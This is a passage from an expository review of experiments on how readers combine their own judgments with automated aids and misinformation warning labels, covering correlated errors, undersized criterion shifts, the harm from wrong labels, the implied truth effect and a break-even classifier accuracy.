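Combining judgments helps considerably less when the reader's and classifier's impressions are correlated. If each is right 70% of the time and their impressions of stories of the same kind correlate at 0.5, together they can reach at most about 72%, rather than 75.3%. Elvers and Elrif (1997), in *The Effects of Correlation and Response Bias in Alerted Monitor Displays*, tested this with people who monitored a system for faults alongside an automatic alarm. The person and the alarm had the same information, partly the same information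 or separate information. Joint sensitivity fell as the overlap grew, and the alarm's benefits did not always outweigh its drawbacks, especially when the overlap was large. Elvers and Elrif thought that a large overlap was probably closer to real life.

Recent comparisons of people with language models also find that their errors overlap. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026) gave the same test items to committees of three people and to a model. The committees were right 62.5% of the time and the model 65.3%, with a correlation of 0.41 between their errors. Someone who always knew which of the two to believe would have been right on 78% to 79% of the items, compared with about 87% if the errors had been independent. The errors of two different models were more strongly correlated, at 0.60, so people remained a more useful second opinion than another model.

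Making a model err differently from people is hard. *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* (2026) found that human and model errors were positively correlated both in forecasting and in a set of social-science studies. It then tested several prompts, such as telling the model to reason against the human view or to use other information. Only one of 12 combinations of prompt and task made the correlation negative.

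People may also fail to allow for overlap between their evidence and the AI's, and so count the same evidence twice. *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust* (2026) shows mathematically that a weak AI can make such a person less accurate than they would be alone. As overlap grows, the AI must be more capable for the pair to beat the person alone, but a less capable AI can beat the pair by itself. Working together is therefore best over a narrower range of AI capability.

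There is little evidence on how large the overlap is for news. Spezzano and colleagues' classifier erred more often on the articles that the students had trouble with. If that pattern holds more widely, the joint accuracies in the table are too high for news.

### How far people actually move their criterion

*Benchmarking Aided Decision Making in a Signal Detection Task* (Bartlett and McCarley, 2017) compared people's aided decisions with the ideal in three experiments with a total of 113 adults. Participants judged whether blue or orange dots were more common in an image. The split was about 52 to 48, which made the task hard but doable. Each person judged 100 images alone and 100 with an aid that had a d′ of 3 and was right 93% of the time. They knew the aid's accuracy rate, saw its answer before each image, and learned after each of their own answers whether they had been right.

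Participants were right about 84% of the time alone and about 90% of the time with the aid. They would have been right 93% of the time if they had always followed the aid.

Bartlett and McCarley compared the result with the predictions of seven rules for combining two judgments. The table gives each rule's predicted d′ minus the d′ that participants achieved, averaged over the three experiments.

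| Rule | How the person decides | Predicted minus actual d′ |
|---|---|---|
| Optimal weighting | Averages both sets of graded evidence, giving more weight to the better judge | +1.00 |
| Uniform weighting | Averages both sets equally | +0.92 |
| Ideal contingent criterion | Moves the criterion by the ideal amount | +0.69 |
| No/no | Answers "blue" only if both judge the image blue | +0.46 |
| Best decides | Always goes with the more accurate of the two | +0.29 |
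| Probability matching | In a disagreement, follows the aid 93% of the time | +0.11 |
| Coin flip | In a disagreement, tosses a coin | −0.27 |

People did better than a coin flip but worse than nearly every other strategy in the comparison. Probability matching came closest to their performance, but they were probably not using it, because it would have required them to shift their criterion much further than they did. They shifted it in the right direction but only about half as far as they should have. It averaged −0.54 after an "orange" verdict and +0.60 after a "blue" one, when the ideal was −1.19 and +1.19.

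In two of the three experiments, the aid also showed a number for the strength of its evidence. Participants appear to have ignored it, since the aid raised their d′ by about as much with the number (0.48 and 0.58) as without it (0.55). Awarding points for correct answers didn't clearly help either. Bartlett and McCarley later tried different formats for the aid's cues in *No Effect of Cue Format on Automation Dependence*, but these didn't improve how well people used the cues.

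Psychologists call these undersized moves "sluggish", and they also occur without automation. *Type-1 and type-2 decisions feature computational noise of similar magnitude* reports tests in which expectations or rewards, rather than an aid, gave people a reason to favour one answer. About 200 people took part in each condition, and in every condition they moved their criterion less than they should have.

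If people are reluctant to shift their criterion, and equally so with every aid, this would matter more with a good aid, because a good aid calls for a bigger shift. Bartlett and McCarley (2020), in *Ironic efficiency in automation-aided signal detection*, gave people aids that were right 60%, 85% or 96% of the time. The two better aids improved people's judgments and the 60% aid did not, yet people came close to the ideal with the 60% aid and fell far short of it with the better ones. The formula for the ideal criterion explains why: for the same person, a 96% aid calls for a shift nearly eight times as large as a 60% aid does, so someone who barely responds to either will fall much further short of the ideal with the 96% aid.

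The formula also has the user's own d′ in the denominator, so a harder task should have the same effect as a better aid. *Leaving money on the table* (Munoz Gomez Andrade, Bartlett and colleagues, 2025) tested both predictions on 127 people by varying the task's difficulty and the aid's accuracy. Participants fell furthest short of the ideal when the aid was most accurate and when the task was hardest. *Suboptimal but intact integration of Bayesian components during perceptual decision-making in autism* found a similar pattern without an aid. People's criteria were further from the ideal as the image got fainter, whether or not they were autistic.

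Judging headlines is hard for most people, which suggests that readers will underuse a good classifier. This is an extrapolation from abstract tasks with dots and numbers, but the one more realistic test, *Measuring the Efficiency of Automation-Aided Performance in a Simulated Baggage Screening Task* (2021), found that people fell even further short of ideal performance than they had in the abstract ones.

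Meyer and Kuchar review experiments in which people kept responding to a warning light that was unrelated to the state of the system. People seem to give every aid moderate weight, so they rely too much on bad aids and too little on good ones.

### Deferring, averaging or moving a criterion?

A reader could produce the same results without moving a criterion. They might form their own opinion and, when the aid's verdict differs, adopt that verdict at random on some fraction of occasions. A reader who moves a criterion will overrule the aid mostly when they feel sure, while one who gives in at random is as likely to do so when sure as when in doubt.

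The two accounts fitted the 2017 data almost equally well. Bartlett and McCarley preferred the sluggish criterion because the other account worked only if people's rates of deferring to the aid were spread evenly from never to always. Tikhomirov, Bartlett and colleagues (2023), in *Identifying inefficient strategies in automation-aided signal detection*, ran two further experiments in which people classified numerical readings at two levels of difficulty. The best-fitting model was a mixture in which people sometimes moved their criterion and sometimes just deferred. If so, people accept some wrong verdicts even when they have good evidence against them, which the pure criterion model would not predict.

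A third possibility is that people average their own estimate with the aid's. Love, Gronau and colleagues (2024), in *In human–machine trust, humans rely on a simple averaging strategy*, asked 89 people to estimate the percentage of blue and orange in a moving display, then to estimate again after seeing a computer's recommendation. The researchers measured how far people moved toward the recommendation, from 0 for ignoring it to 1 for adopting it. The average was 0.57 in the first phase, when the recommendations were always within 1.5 percentage points of the truth. It fell to 0.32 in the second phase, when they could be off by up to 10 points, and rose to 0.46 in the third, when they were accurate again.

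These weights show the same middling response as the experiments with yes-or-no verdicts. In the first phase, people's own estimates were off by about three points and the recommendations by less than one. A rough calculation that treats the two errors as independent puts the best weight at about 0.95, far above the 0.57 people used. In the second phase, the best weight was just under 0.3, close to what people used. When the recommendations became accurate again, people trusted them less than in the first phase, and their final estimates were worse.

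Love and colleagues also asked whether people treat surprising advice differently. Someone might distrust a recommendation far from their own estimate, or might take it as a sign that they were wrong. In at least one of the two accurate phases, 77 of the 89 people were best described by a straight line, meaning that they moved the same proportion of the way toward the advice whatever its distance. This was true of 36 people in both phases. Only four people consistently doubted themselves more when the advice was further away, and nobody consistently doubted the computer more.

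When the aid is a classifier's verdict, averaging and moving the criterion are harder to tell apart than they seem. A reader who treats "false" as a fixed number and adds it to their own impression has, in effect, moved their criterion by a fixed amount. The ideal reader calculates that amount from the odds, while the averaging reader uses a rough weight and adjusts it with experience.

News readers get little of that experience. Love's participants made the same kind of judgment repeatedly and saw the right answer each time. Soll and Larrick's earlier experiments used varied questions and gave no answers, and people switched between ignoring advice, adopting it and averaging it with their own answer. Love and colleagues think the variety and lack of feedback may explain this switching, and both conditions also apply to people reading a news feed.

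## What happens when a warning is wrong?

The experiments with dots and numbers don't show how people respond to wrong labels on news. Tafur and Sarkar (2023), in *User Perceptions of Automatic Fake News Detection*, tested readers on news with a classifier that made both kinds of mistake. They measured the effects of right and wrong labels separately for true and false stories, which they say no earlier study had done.

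### Forty readers and a 70% classifier

Tafur and Sarkar recruited 40 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. Each participant judged 40 articles as real or fake. Each article was a headline and one paragraph about health, politics, climate change, world news or COVID-19, and half of the articles were true. For 20 of the articles, participants also saw a label with a detection system's verdict.

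The system was imaginary, and the researchers assigned its labels themselves. They mislabeled six of every 20 articles, three true and three false, chosen at random, so 70% of the labels were right. Half the participants saw labels on one batch of 20 articles and half saw them on the other, so the researchers had answers for every article with and without a label.

| Label | Accuracy on false stories | Accuracy on true stories | Average |
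|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.0% | 58.0% | 60.5% |
| Any | 75.3% | 60.8% | 68.0% |
| Right | 85.7% | 72.1% | 78.9% |
| Wrong | 50.8% | 34.2% | 42.5% |

Labels raised accuracy by 12 percentage points on false stories but only 3 on true ones, for an overall gain of 7.5. Participants did worst on true stories with a wrong warning, disbelieving about two thirds of them. They had disbelieved 42% of true stories without labels, so a wrong warning added about 24 mistakes per 100 true stories. Wrongly labeling a false story as real added about 12 mistakes per 100 false stories.

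These two mistakes differ because participants responded more strongly to "fake" labels than to "real" ones. Based on the published averages, they answered "fake" on about 80% of the stories with a warning, and would have done so on about 57% of the same mix of stories without one. They answered "real" on about 65% of the stories labeled real, compared with about 52% without the label.

In Tafur and Sarkar's study, right and wrong labels swayed participants about equally. Tafur and Sarkar stress that participants agreed with wrong labels 57.8% of the time, but participants without labels misjudged 39.5% of stories anyway, so the wrong labels added about 18 points. Right labels also added about 18 points, raising agreement from 60.5% to 78.9%. Tafur and Sarkar take the difference between 78.9% and 57.8% as a sign that people follow the classifier more readily when it is right. But there was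 already a 21-point gap without labels, because participants were right more often than wrong.

The researchers conclude that no warning may be better than a wrong one. This is true for a single story, but a platform can't withhold only the wrong warnings, because it doesn't know which ones are wrong.

The experiment was also small. Only 240 answers were about wrongly labeled articles, and they all concerned the same 12. If those articles happened to be hard, participants would have done badly on them anyway. Tafur and Sarkar could check this against the group that saw no labels, but they don't report that group's accuracy on those 12 articles separately. They also report a p-value below one in a hundred billion for the overall improvement, which is hard to reconcile with how widely 40 people's scores varied. The improvement is probably still real, since the p-value would be about 0.006 if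 each participant's two scores were unrelated.

The design has other limits. Participants paid by the task may have hurried, although the researchers chose workers with good records and checked how long they took. The study tested only one level of classifier accuracy. Half the stories were false, so 70% of the warnings were right. The same classifier's warnings would be right less often in a feed with few false stories. The classifier's mistakes were also spread across stories at random, whereas a real classifier may make mistakes on stories that readers also find hard to judge.

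### A smaller gain from optional advice

Snijders, Conijn and colleagues (2022), in *Humans and Algorithms Detecting Fake News*, had found a much smaller benefit from a similar classifier. Their 110 participants, most of them Dutch university students, made 1,610 judgments of American news articles. For each article, they judged whether it was real or fake and rated their confidence from 1 to 5. They could then ask for an algorithm's advice and change their answer. They asked for it 81% of the time. Finally, they learned whether the article was real.

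The algorithm's advice was right 67% of the time. Participants knew that the algorithm made mistakes, but not how many. Their accuracy was 64% before the advice and 66% after it, a difference that could be due to chance (p = 0.16).

Tafur and Sarkar attribute their larger gain to differences in design. Their participants couldn't choose when to see a label and never learned the right answers. Both differences could matter, because people who have just committed to an answer may want to defend it, and people who learn the truth after each story notice the algorithm's mistakes. Snijders and colleagues found that participants followed the advice less as its mistakes added up.

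Yet participants in the two experiments responded to correct and incorrect labels in almost the same way. The right-hand column below comes from the numbers Snijders and colleagues give for each combination of first answer, advice and final answer.

| | Tafur and Sarkar | Snijders and colleagues, stories with advice |
|---|---|---|
| Share of labels that were right | 70% | 67% |
| Accuracy without a label | 60.5% | 62.5% |
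| Accuracy with a right label | 78.9% | 77% |
| Accuracy with a wrong label | 42.5% | 41% |
| Accuracy with any label | 68.0% | 65% |

The students gained less mainly because they started two points higher and had slightly worse advice. They also got no advice on a fifth of the stories, which reduced their gain further. Some of the remaining difference may be due to chance, since the margin of error on Tafur and Sarkar's 7.5 points is roughly five points either way.

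Because the students answered before they saw any advice, their answers show more directly how a single mistake by the algorithm affects judgment. Students dropped a right answer in 41% of the roughly 280 cases where the algorithm disagreed with it. When they were wrong and the algorithm was right, they switched 45% of the time, so they were only slightly more likely to accept a right correction than a wrong one. On stories with wrong advice, their accuracy fell from 65% to 41%.

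The students' decision did depend on how sure they felt about the story. For each additional point of confidence above a student's own average, the odds of following contrary advice fell by more than half. Students who were more confident in general followed it about as often as other students. Snijders and colleagues therefore argue that experiments need several confidence ratings per person, because researchers can't tell from a single rating whether the person is generally confident or the story was easy.

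In this experiment, confidence was a weak guide to accuracy. Each additional point of confidence raised the odds that the final answer was right by only about 15%. Readers who ignore warnings when they feel sure will therefore resist some wrong warnings, but they will also resist correct warnings on false stories that they feel sure are true.

### Tainted truth

A wrong warning can also make people doubt what they already know. Psychologists who study eyewitness memory found that people who were told an account of an event contained errors also rejected some of its accurate details, which is called the tainted truth effect.

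In an online experiment in April 2017, 434 American adults watched a four-minute video of speeches in the US House of Representatives. They then read one of three versions of an article about the speeches. One version was accurate, one contained false details, and one was too vague to help or mislead. Half the readers of each version then saw a warning that some of the information in the article was inaccurate. Finally, everyone answered 20 questions about the video.

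Readers of the vague article got 59% of the questions right. Those who read the accurate article without a warning got about 75% right, because the article reminded them of what they had seen. Those who read the same article and then saw the incorrect warning got about 69% right, so the warning removed roughly 40% of the article's benefit. It also lowered readers' credibility ratings of the article by about 0.6 points on a five-point scale and about doubled how often they chose "none of the answers are correct".

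The evidence for the effect on memory is thin. Memory was worse after a warning for all three sets of facts the researchers tested, but the drop was statistically significant for only one. The warning also didn't identify any particular claim, and it came after people had read the article. A classifier's warning usually appears with the story, before the reader has formed a view.

The harm was also much smaller than on Tafur and Sarkar's true stories. These readers had watched the speeches themselves, so this is as we would expect if people rely on a warning when they have little other information. But the experiment measured memory rather than belief, so the sizes of the two effects aren't strictly comparable.

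*On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information* (He, Horne and Nevo, 2026) cites Horne and Nevo (2025) for the finding that wrong labels can reduce trust in accurate news, and for the idea that readers often treat a label as a quick cue instead of a prompt to think harder. Wrong written verdicts can have a similar effect. In experiments by He and colleagues, a chatbot's wrong verdicts lowered trust in true headlines by about one point on a five-point scale. *Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment* (2023) also reports lower belief in true headlines that a language model had mislabeled.

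### When readers see one another's answers

On social media, readers see labels alongside comments from other people, who might catch a classifier's mistake. Lu, Li and colleagues (2022) tested this in *The Effects of AI-based Credibility Indicators*, with 538 people in one experiment and 1,098 in another. Each participant judged ten stories about COVID-19 from a set of 40, half of them true. After giving a first answer, participants in the social conditions saw the final answers of everyone before them in a chain of about 11 people. They then gave their own final answer and said how likely they were to share the story.

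Some participants also saw an AI model's prediction, either with the story or after their first answer. The model was a real classifier that the researchers had trained on health misinformation, and it was right on 75% of the true stories and 75% of the false ones. Other participants judged the same stories without it, so the comparison accounts for the possibility that the classifier's mistakes fell on hard stories. Tafur and Sarkar's published averages can't rule out that possibility.

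The classifier's correct predictions made participants more accurate and its incorrect predictions made them less accurate, even though participants could also see what other people thought. In the first experiment, the improvement from correct predictions was small, about 0.15 standard deviations, and the classifier had no clear effect across all stories. The second experiment added pictures and no longer told participants that half the news was false, but correct and incorrect predictions had the same effects.

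Other readers did not correct the classifier's mistakes. When the classifier was wrong, the majority verdict in a chain also became less accurate, and the drop was the same size however long the chain was. Everyone in a chain had seen the same wrong prediction, so their answers were not independent. A participant who saw five people call a true story fake might have taken this as five independent opinions.

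Lu and colleagues also found that a prediction made little difference when it matched a participant's first answer, but made the participant more likely to switch when it contradicted that answer, even if most earlier readers also disagreed with the classifier. They suggest that people may take the disagreement as a sign that the AI has information they lack. This is sometimes true of a classifier that uses data on how a story spreads or who published it, but a reader who sees only the label can't tell.

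The labels had less effect on sharing. When the classifier was wrong, participants said they were about 4 to 6 percentage points less likely to share true news and 2 to 4 points more likely to share false news. None of these differences was statistically significant. They are also based on what people said they would do in a paid task, so they are weak evidence for or against an effect on sharing on a real platform.

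### Deepfake videos

Classifier predictions can also help or harm people's judgments of video. In *Deepfake detection by human crowds, machines, and machine-informed crowds* (2022), Groh and colleagues showed 15,016 people authentic videos and deepfakes, which are videos manipulated by AI, in two online studies. People and the leading detection model were about equally accurate. People who could see the model's prediction were more accurate than either alone, but wrong predictions often made them less accurate.

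*Diverse Misinformation* (2022) reports accuracy of 66% for people, 65% for the model and 73% for people with the model. The 9,492 participants who used the model first gave their own answer, then saw the model's estimate of how likely the video was to be fake, and could revise. Snijders and colleagues used a similar procedure and an equally accurate aid, but the gain here was about three times as large. One possible reason is that people and the model made different kinds of mistakes, so each could correct some of the other's. Another is that participants saw an estimated likelihood instead of a yes-or-no label.

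Participants in these studies knew they were looking for fakes. In a separate survey for *Diverse Misinformation*, viewers who had not been told to look for deepfakes identified videos correctly only 51% of the time, about as often as by guessing. People scrolling through a feed may be more like those viewers. If so, they would have little evidence of their own for overruling a label, whether it was right or wrong.

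### Automation bias or sensible use of advice?

In the two news experiments with comparable figures, one wrong label lowered accuracy by roughly 18 to 24 percentage points. This means the label led about one reader in five to misjudge a story they would have judged correctly without it. Most readers weren't affected, because they either would have been wrong anyway or kept their own answer.

Tafur and Sarkar see signs of "overtrust" in this, and point to four participants who agreed with every label they saw. But those four were right on 70% of the labeled stories, because 70% of the labels were correct, while the group as a whole was right on 68%. On average, participants lost slightly more correct answers by overruling the classifier than they gained.

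Tafur and Sarkar's participants disbelieved 66% of the true stories with a wrong warning. In the signal detection model, an ideal reader of about the same skill would disbelieve about 91%. By that standard, the participants followed the labels too little, even though the labels caused them to make many mistakes.

However, a good result doesn't show that people had a good reason for what they did. Tafur and Sarkar's participants never learned whether a label had been right, and neither did Lu's while they were judging stories, so they couldn't learn from experience how far to trust the classifier. They may have given it the moderate weight that people seem to give any aid. Barragan and colleagues put random labels beside pairs of faces, and those labels swayed people too. In *That's another doom I haven't thought about* (2025), participants used labels that marked images as made by AI to judge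 whether the accompanying claims were true, although an image's origin doesn't settle that. They continued to do so when some of the labels were wrong.

The students in Snijders and colleagues' study, who learned the right answers, followed the advice less as it made more mistakes. This suggests that people rely less on faulty advice when they can find out it was wrong, rather than simply deferring to machines.

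Strictly defined, automation bias also requires that the label replace the reader's own checking, and the evidence for this is weak. In Lu's experiments, people who saw the label first gave different initial answers from those who had to answer before seeing it, but final accuracy was about the same either way. If seeing the label first had stopped people from thinking about the story, they should have been misled more often. The participants earned money for correct answers, though, and people reading news for pleasure may put in less effort.

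Tafur and Sarkar's readers also had little to check the label against. The students in the flight simulator had reliable gauges, but these readers had only a headline and a paragraph. To find better evidence, they would have had to leave the page and search, and the researchers didn't record whether anyone did.

People also follow warnings that don't come from machines. Horne (2025), in *Does the Source of a Warning Matter?*, compared warnings from several sources on false information and found that those from AI were only modestly more effective than the others, and no more effective among people who trusted news organizations. The tainted truth experiment didn't mention software, but its wrong warning still made people doubt an accurate article.

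Most of the harm in these experiments therefore looks like what we should expect when people take advice that is usually right from a source they can't easily check. It is less clear whether readers would stop following a bad classifier. The classifiers here were right between 65% and 75% of the time, which is accurate enough that most readers benefit from following them. To find out whether readers follow them for that reason, an experiment would have to show different groups the same stories with labels of different accuracy. If people followed labels that were right 50% of the time just as readily, the habit that helped Tafur and Sarkar's participants would only add mistakes.

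## What happens to stories that carry no warning?

Tafur and Sarkar's system labeled stories as either "fake" or "real". Most systems in use mark only suspect stories, so readers see many stories with no label and have to decide what the missing label means. A classifier or a fact-checker may have checked the story and passed it, or may never have checked it.

Readers who assume that every unmarked story has passed a check will believe too many false ones, while readers who assume that the classifier misses a lot will doubt true stories that it correctly left unmarked.

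### How much silence should count

Bayes' rule gives the right amount of belief. Call the share of stories that the system checks q. Of the stories it checks, it puts a warning on a share h of the false ones and a share f of the true ones. If it is equally likely to check true and false stories, then:

odds that an unmarked story is true = odds beforehand × (1 − q × f) ÷ (1 − q × h)

Suppose that half of all stories are false, and that a system marks 80% of the false stories it checks and 20% of the true ones. If it checks every story, 80% of unmarked stories are true. If it checks half of them, 60% are true, and if it checks a tenth, 52% are. The absence of a warning therefore deserves much more weight when a classifier checks every story than when fact-checkers reach only a few.

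*The Implied Truth Effect* (Pennycook, Bear and colleagues, 2020) presents a model in which a rational reader believes an unmarked headline more than if the system issued no warnings at all. The paper calls this increase the implied truth effect. The increase is reasonable, because unmarked stories are more likely to be true, but it also raises belief in every false story that the system failed to mark.

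### Testing the implied truth effect

In the first experiment, 5,271 Americans on Mechanical Turk rated 24 political headlines, half of them false. One group saw no warnings, and the other saw the line "Disputed by 3rd Party Fact-Checkers" under six of the 12 false headlines.

On a scale from 0 to 1, false headlines had an average accuracy rating of 0.220 in the group that saw no warnings. In the group that saw warnings on some headlines, the average was 0.187 for false headlines with a warning and 0.229 for false headlines without one. Unmarked true headlines were also rated higher in this group, at 0.542 compared with 0.530. The warnings made people more willing to rate unmarked headlines as accurate (a shift in criterion, in signal detection terms), but no better at telling which of them were true.

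The shift was tiny compared with what the evidence justified. Twelve of the 18 unmarked headlines were true, so someone who had given a headline a 50% chance of being true should have raised that estimate to 67%. But participants didn't know how many headlines the fact-checkers had examined, and many may have overlooked the small warning. Only 21.5% of those asked said that fact-checkers had verified the unmarked headlines.

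In a second experiment with much more noticeable warnings, 1,568 people who share political content online said whether they would consider sharing each of 32 headlines, half of them false. One group saw a red "FALSE" stamp on 12 of the 16 false headlines. Another group also saw a "TRUE" stamp on 12 of the 16 true headlines. The instructions said that the website Snopes had checked 75% of the headlines, and explained what a missing stamp could mean.

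The last two rows of this table combine the stamped and unstamped headlines.

| Headlines participants would consider sharing | No stamps | "FALSE" stamps only | "FALSE" and "TRUE" stamps |
|---|---|---|---|
| False, stamped | – | 16.1% | 13.7% |
| False, unstamped | 29.8% | 36.2% | 26.9% |
| True, stamped | – | – | 46.0% |
| True, unstamped | 40.9% | 44.5% | 35.2% |
| All false | 29.8% | 21.1% | 17.0% |
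| All true | 40.9% | 44.5% | 43.3% |

When "FALSE" was the only stamp used, willingness to share unstamped false headlines rose by 6.4 percentage points. That increase was almost half as large as the drop for stamped false headlines. The stamps still did more good than harm because they covered three quarters of the false headlines.

Pennycook and colleagues warn that if a platform marks fewer than a third of false headlines, its warnings will increase belief in false news overall. The break-even point is 32% based on the sharing figures and about 21% based on the accuracy ratings from the first experiment. Both estimates hold only if readers trust unmarked headlines just as much when warnings are rare. The researchers acknowledge that the effect may be smaller if people think most headlines go unchecked.

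If fact-checkers make no mistakes and mark half of the false headlines, the absence of a warning doubles the odds that a headline is true. If they mark a tenth, it raises the odds by only 11%. If readers' reactions to a missing warning shrank in proportion to the logarithm of the factor by which the odds rise, warnings would reduce average belief in false headlines however few warnings there were. The danger is that readers overestimate how much the system checks. In the group that saw only "FALSE" stamps, 38.3% said that the unstamped headlines had been verified, although they had been told that some were unchecked.

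Adding "TRUE" stamps cut that figure to 16.0% and removed the implied truth effect. It also made people less willing to share unstamped headlines, true or false, than if there had been no stamps. The model had predicted no change. Perhaps people who can choose between headlines prefer to share ones stamped "TRUE".

### Later evidence

Clayton, Blair and colleagues ran an independent test two months before Pennycook's first experiment and published it in *Real Solutions for Fake News* (2021). They showed 2,561 people nine headlines about American politics, six of them false. For some participants, four of the false headlines had a tag underneath that read either "Disputed" or "Rated false" by Snopes and PolitiFact.

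The tags reduced belief in the false headlines that carried them. People accepted 29% of false headlines as accurate without tags, 19% with a "Disputed" tag and 16% with a "Rated false" tag. Belief in the untagged false headlines rose by 0.02 points on a four-point scale in the "Disputed" group and 0.04 in the "Rated false" group. Neither rise was statistically significant, but both were close to the 0.03 that Pennycook and Rand had reported in an early draft. The experiment was too small to detect an effect of that size, so its results don't confirm the implied truth effect or count against it.

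In *Reliability Matters*, Seo, Lee and colleagues (2024) interpret their results as evidence against it. In three experiments, 2,692 people on Mechanical Turk rated the accuracy of 24 headlines about COVID-19, half of them false, on a scale from 1 to 7. Every false headline carried a warning that an AI system had disputed it, and no true headline did. Some participants also saw a bar chart with each warning, supposedly showing how the system had scored the story's content, source and user comments.

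In the first experiment, people who saw the charts gave lower ratings to true headlines, which had neither a chart nor a warning. The charts had no clear effect on ratings of false headlines. Seo and colleagues suspect that participants learned from the charts what to look for, then searched for false stories that the system had missed. In the second experiment, charts that showed in red how false a story was lowered ratings of false headlines from 3.17 to 2.89. The drop for true headlines was smaller and not statistically significant.

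The third experiment tested whether people's doubts about the system affected their ratings. Its 968 participants judged half the headlines after reading that the AI was "pretty unreliable" and would probably make many mistakes, and the other half after reading that it was "pretty reliable" and probably wouldn't. The average rating of true headlines was 5.35 with the first description and 5.68 with the second. For false headlines, the averages were 2.16 and 2.14, although ratings fell among people who saw warnings without charts.

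Seo and colleagues conclude that participants suspected the system had missed some false stories, and that describing it as reliable eased this suspicion. This fits Dixon's finding that people rely less on the absence of an alert when they know an aid misses things. The result doesn't contradict the implied truth effect, because the study had no group without warnings and so can't show whether a rating of 5.35 was higher or lower than the true headlines would have received without them. The Bayesian model also predicts that people will believe unmarked stories more when the system is more reliable, which is what happened.

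The experiment is also weak evidence of how readers treat a classifier that misses false headlines. The researchers only described the classifier as missing some, but it marked every one. Each participant read both descriptions of its reliability, so some may have guessed what the researchers expected. Ratings of false headlines were already near the bottom of the scale, so they had little room to fall. The user comments shown with those headlines also disputed them.

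### Doubt that spreads to true news

Warnings can also make people doubt true stories that carry no warning. Before showing any headlines, Clayton and colleagues gave some participants a general message about misleading articles, modeled on Facebook's tips for spotting false news. It lowered belief in false headlines by 0.08 points on the four-point scale and belief in true ones by 0.12. The difference between these two drops could be due to chance, so the message seems to have made people more suspicious of headlines in general without helping them tell true from false.

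The tags on individual headlines did not reduce belief in true headlines. The general message did not measurably reduce it either when people also saw "Rated false" tags. Tags may reassure readers by showing them which stories to doubt, but the result for the combination was one of several comparisons and could be due to chance.

Hoes, Aitken and colleagues (2024), in *Prominent misinformation interventions reduce misperceptions but increase scepticism*, tested other ways of fighting misinformation on 6,127 people in the United States, Poland and Hong Kong. Participants saw two Facebook posts containing fact-checks, news reports about misinformation or tips on judging news, then rated three true claims and two false ones. Each kind of post had two versions. Four of the six versions increased doubt about true claims in the United States and four did so in Poland, but none had a clear effect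 in Hong Kong.

The two versions of the fact-check were the only posts that improved discernment in the United States. They lowered belief in false claims by 0.35 and 0.37 points on a four-point scale, but the version that emphasized who had made the false claim also lowered belief in true claims, by 0.11 points. In Poland, none of the posts improved discernment, and one version of the news reports made it worse. When Hoes and colleagues questioned the American participants again a week later, all the effects had disappeared.

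Even the fact-check that lowered belief in true claims by only 0.11 points could do more harm than good if most of what people read is true. If lowering belief in a true claim by one point does as much harm as lowering belief in a false claim by one point does good, the fact-check does net harm when fewer than about 23% of the claims people read are false. Hoes and colleagues make the same argument in general terms.

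But these posts were general messages rather than labels on particular stories, and general messages don't always reduce trust in true news. In *Striking the balance between fake and real*, Hameleers and van der Meer showed 1,105 Americans messages that either warned of the threat of misinformation or put that threat in the context of how much honest information exists. They found no direct overall effect on people's ability to tell true from false.

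The evidence for labels on individual stories is more favorable. Martel and Rand (2023), in *Misinformation warning labels are widely effective*, reviewed the research and concluded that such labels reduce belief in misinformation and its spread, generally across party lines. This is compatible with the implied truth effect, which Rand also helped identify, because labels can reduce belief in the stories that carry them while slightly raising belief in unlabeled stories.

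*Fact-checker warning labels are effective even for those who distrust fact-checkers* (Martel and Rand, 2024) later combined 21 experiments with 14,133 participants. According to MIT Sloan, the labels reduced belief in false headlines even among the quarter of participants who trusted fact-checkers least. However, the experiments labeled a high proportion of the false posts, which left few unlabeled ones to gain credibility from the implied truth effect. Real systems leave far more false stories unlabeled.

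### How rarely systems confirm true stories

Labels like Pennycook's "TRUE" stamps are rare outside the laboratory. Wack and Warren examined 115,952 verdicts from 39 fact-checking organizations and found that only 8% were "true". Among the 26 organizations with at least 500 published checks, the median share of "true" verdicts was 1.1%. The overall share fell from 13% in 2015–2018 to 5% in 2022–2024.

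This shortage partly reflects which claims fact-checkers choose. One organization, Wisconsin Watch, answers readers' questions with a yes or a no, and 73.7% of its verdicts were "true". Grok, which also answers whatever users ask, rated about half of the posts they asked about as true.

Some Community Notes say that a post is not misleading, but X's rules keep these notes from appearing under posts. Contributors wrote 2,981 of them about posts in Wack and Warren's sample. Other contributors rated these notes "Helpful" more often than notes criticizing posts (60.6% versus 50.0%). X says it plans to make such notes eligible for "Helpful" status.

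Wack and Warren's figures also show that readers can learn little from the absence of a note. Of the posts that Grok judged false, 93.0% displayed no note, compared with 98.4% of those it judged true. Knowing that a post has no note therefore raises the chance that it is true from 51.4% to only about 53%. These figures rely on Grok's verdicts, which are imperfect. In a sample of posts on which a second AI model, from Perplexity, could reach a conclusion, it agreed with 84% of Grok's "true" verdicts and 80% of its "false" ones.

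Readers can infer even less from a missing warning when a post is new. Of the 968 posts in the sample that displayed a note, only 5.7% had one before a user first asked Grok about the post. The median delay between that first question and the note was 7.3 hours. Facebook's early "Disputed" tags took more than three days to appear after fact-checkers had disputed a story, according to a leaked company email that Pennycook and colleagues cite.

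A classifier could avoid both the delay and the shortage of confirmations by labeling every story as soon as it appears. But it would then label every falsehood it missed "true". In the earlier example of 1,000 stories, 20 of the 740 stories labeled "true" would be false.

Those 20 labels may do little more damage than having no label would. In Pennycook's second experiment, when the only stamps were "FALSE" ones, a missing stamp raised willingness to share false headlines by 6.4 points. A "TRUE" stamp raised willingness to share true headlines by 5.1 points. Participants seem to have taken a missing stamp as an endorsement about as strong as a "TRUE" stamp, but the comparison is indirect because no false headline in that experiment was stamped "TRUE".

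## When does a moderately accurate classifier still help overall?

In Tafur and Sarkar's experiment, a wrong label harmed readers' judgments about as much as a right label improved them. Readers still gained overall because 70% of the labels were right. With a less accurate classifier, the gain would have shrunk and eventually become a loss. The published figures give a rough estimate of the break-even accuracy when half the stories are false, but it would be different in a real feed, where far fewer stories are false.

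### The break-even point

Every label is either right or wrong, so if p is the classifier's accuracy:

aided accuracy = p × accuracy with right labels + (1 − p) × accuracy with wrong labels

Tafur and Sarkar's readers judged 78.9% of stories correctly when the label was right and 42.5% when it was wrong. With p at 0.7, the formula gives 68.0%, which is what they scored. Without labels they scored 60.5%. Labels would therefore have made no difference at a classifier accuracy of:

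p = (60.5 − 42.5) ÷ (78.9 − 42.5) = 49.5%

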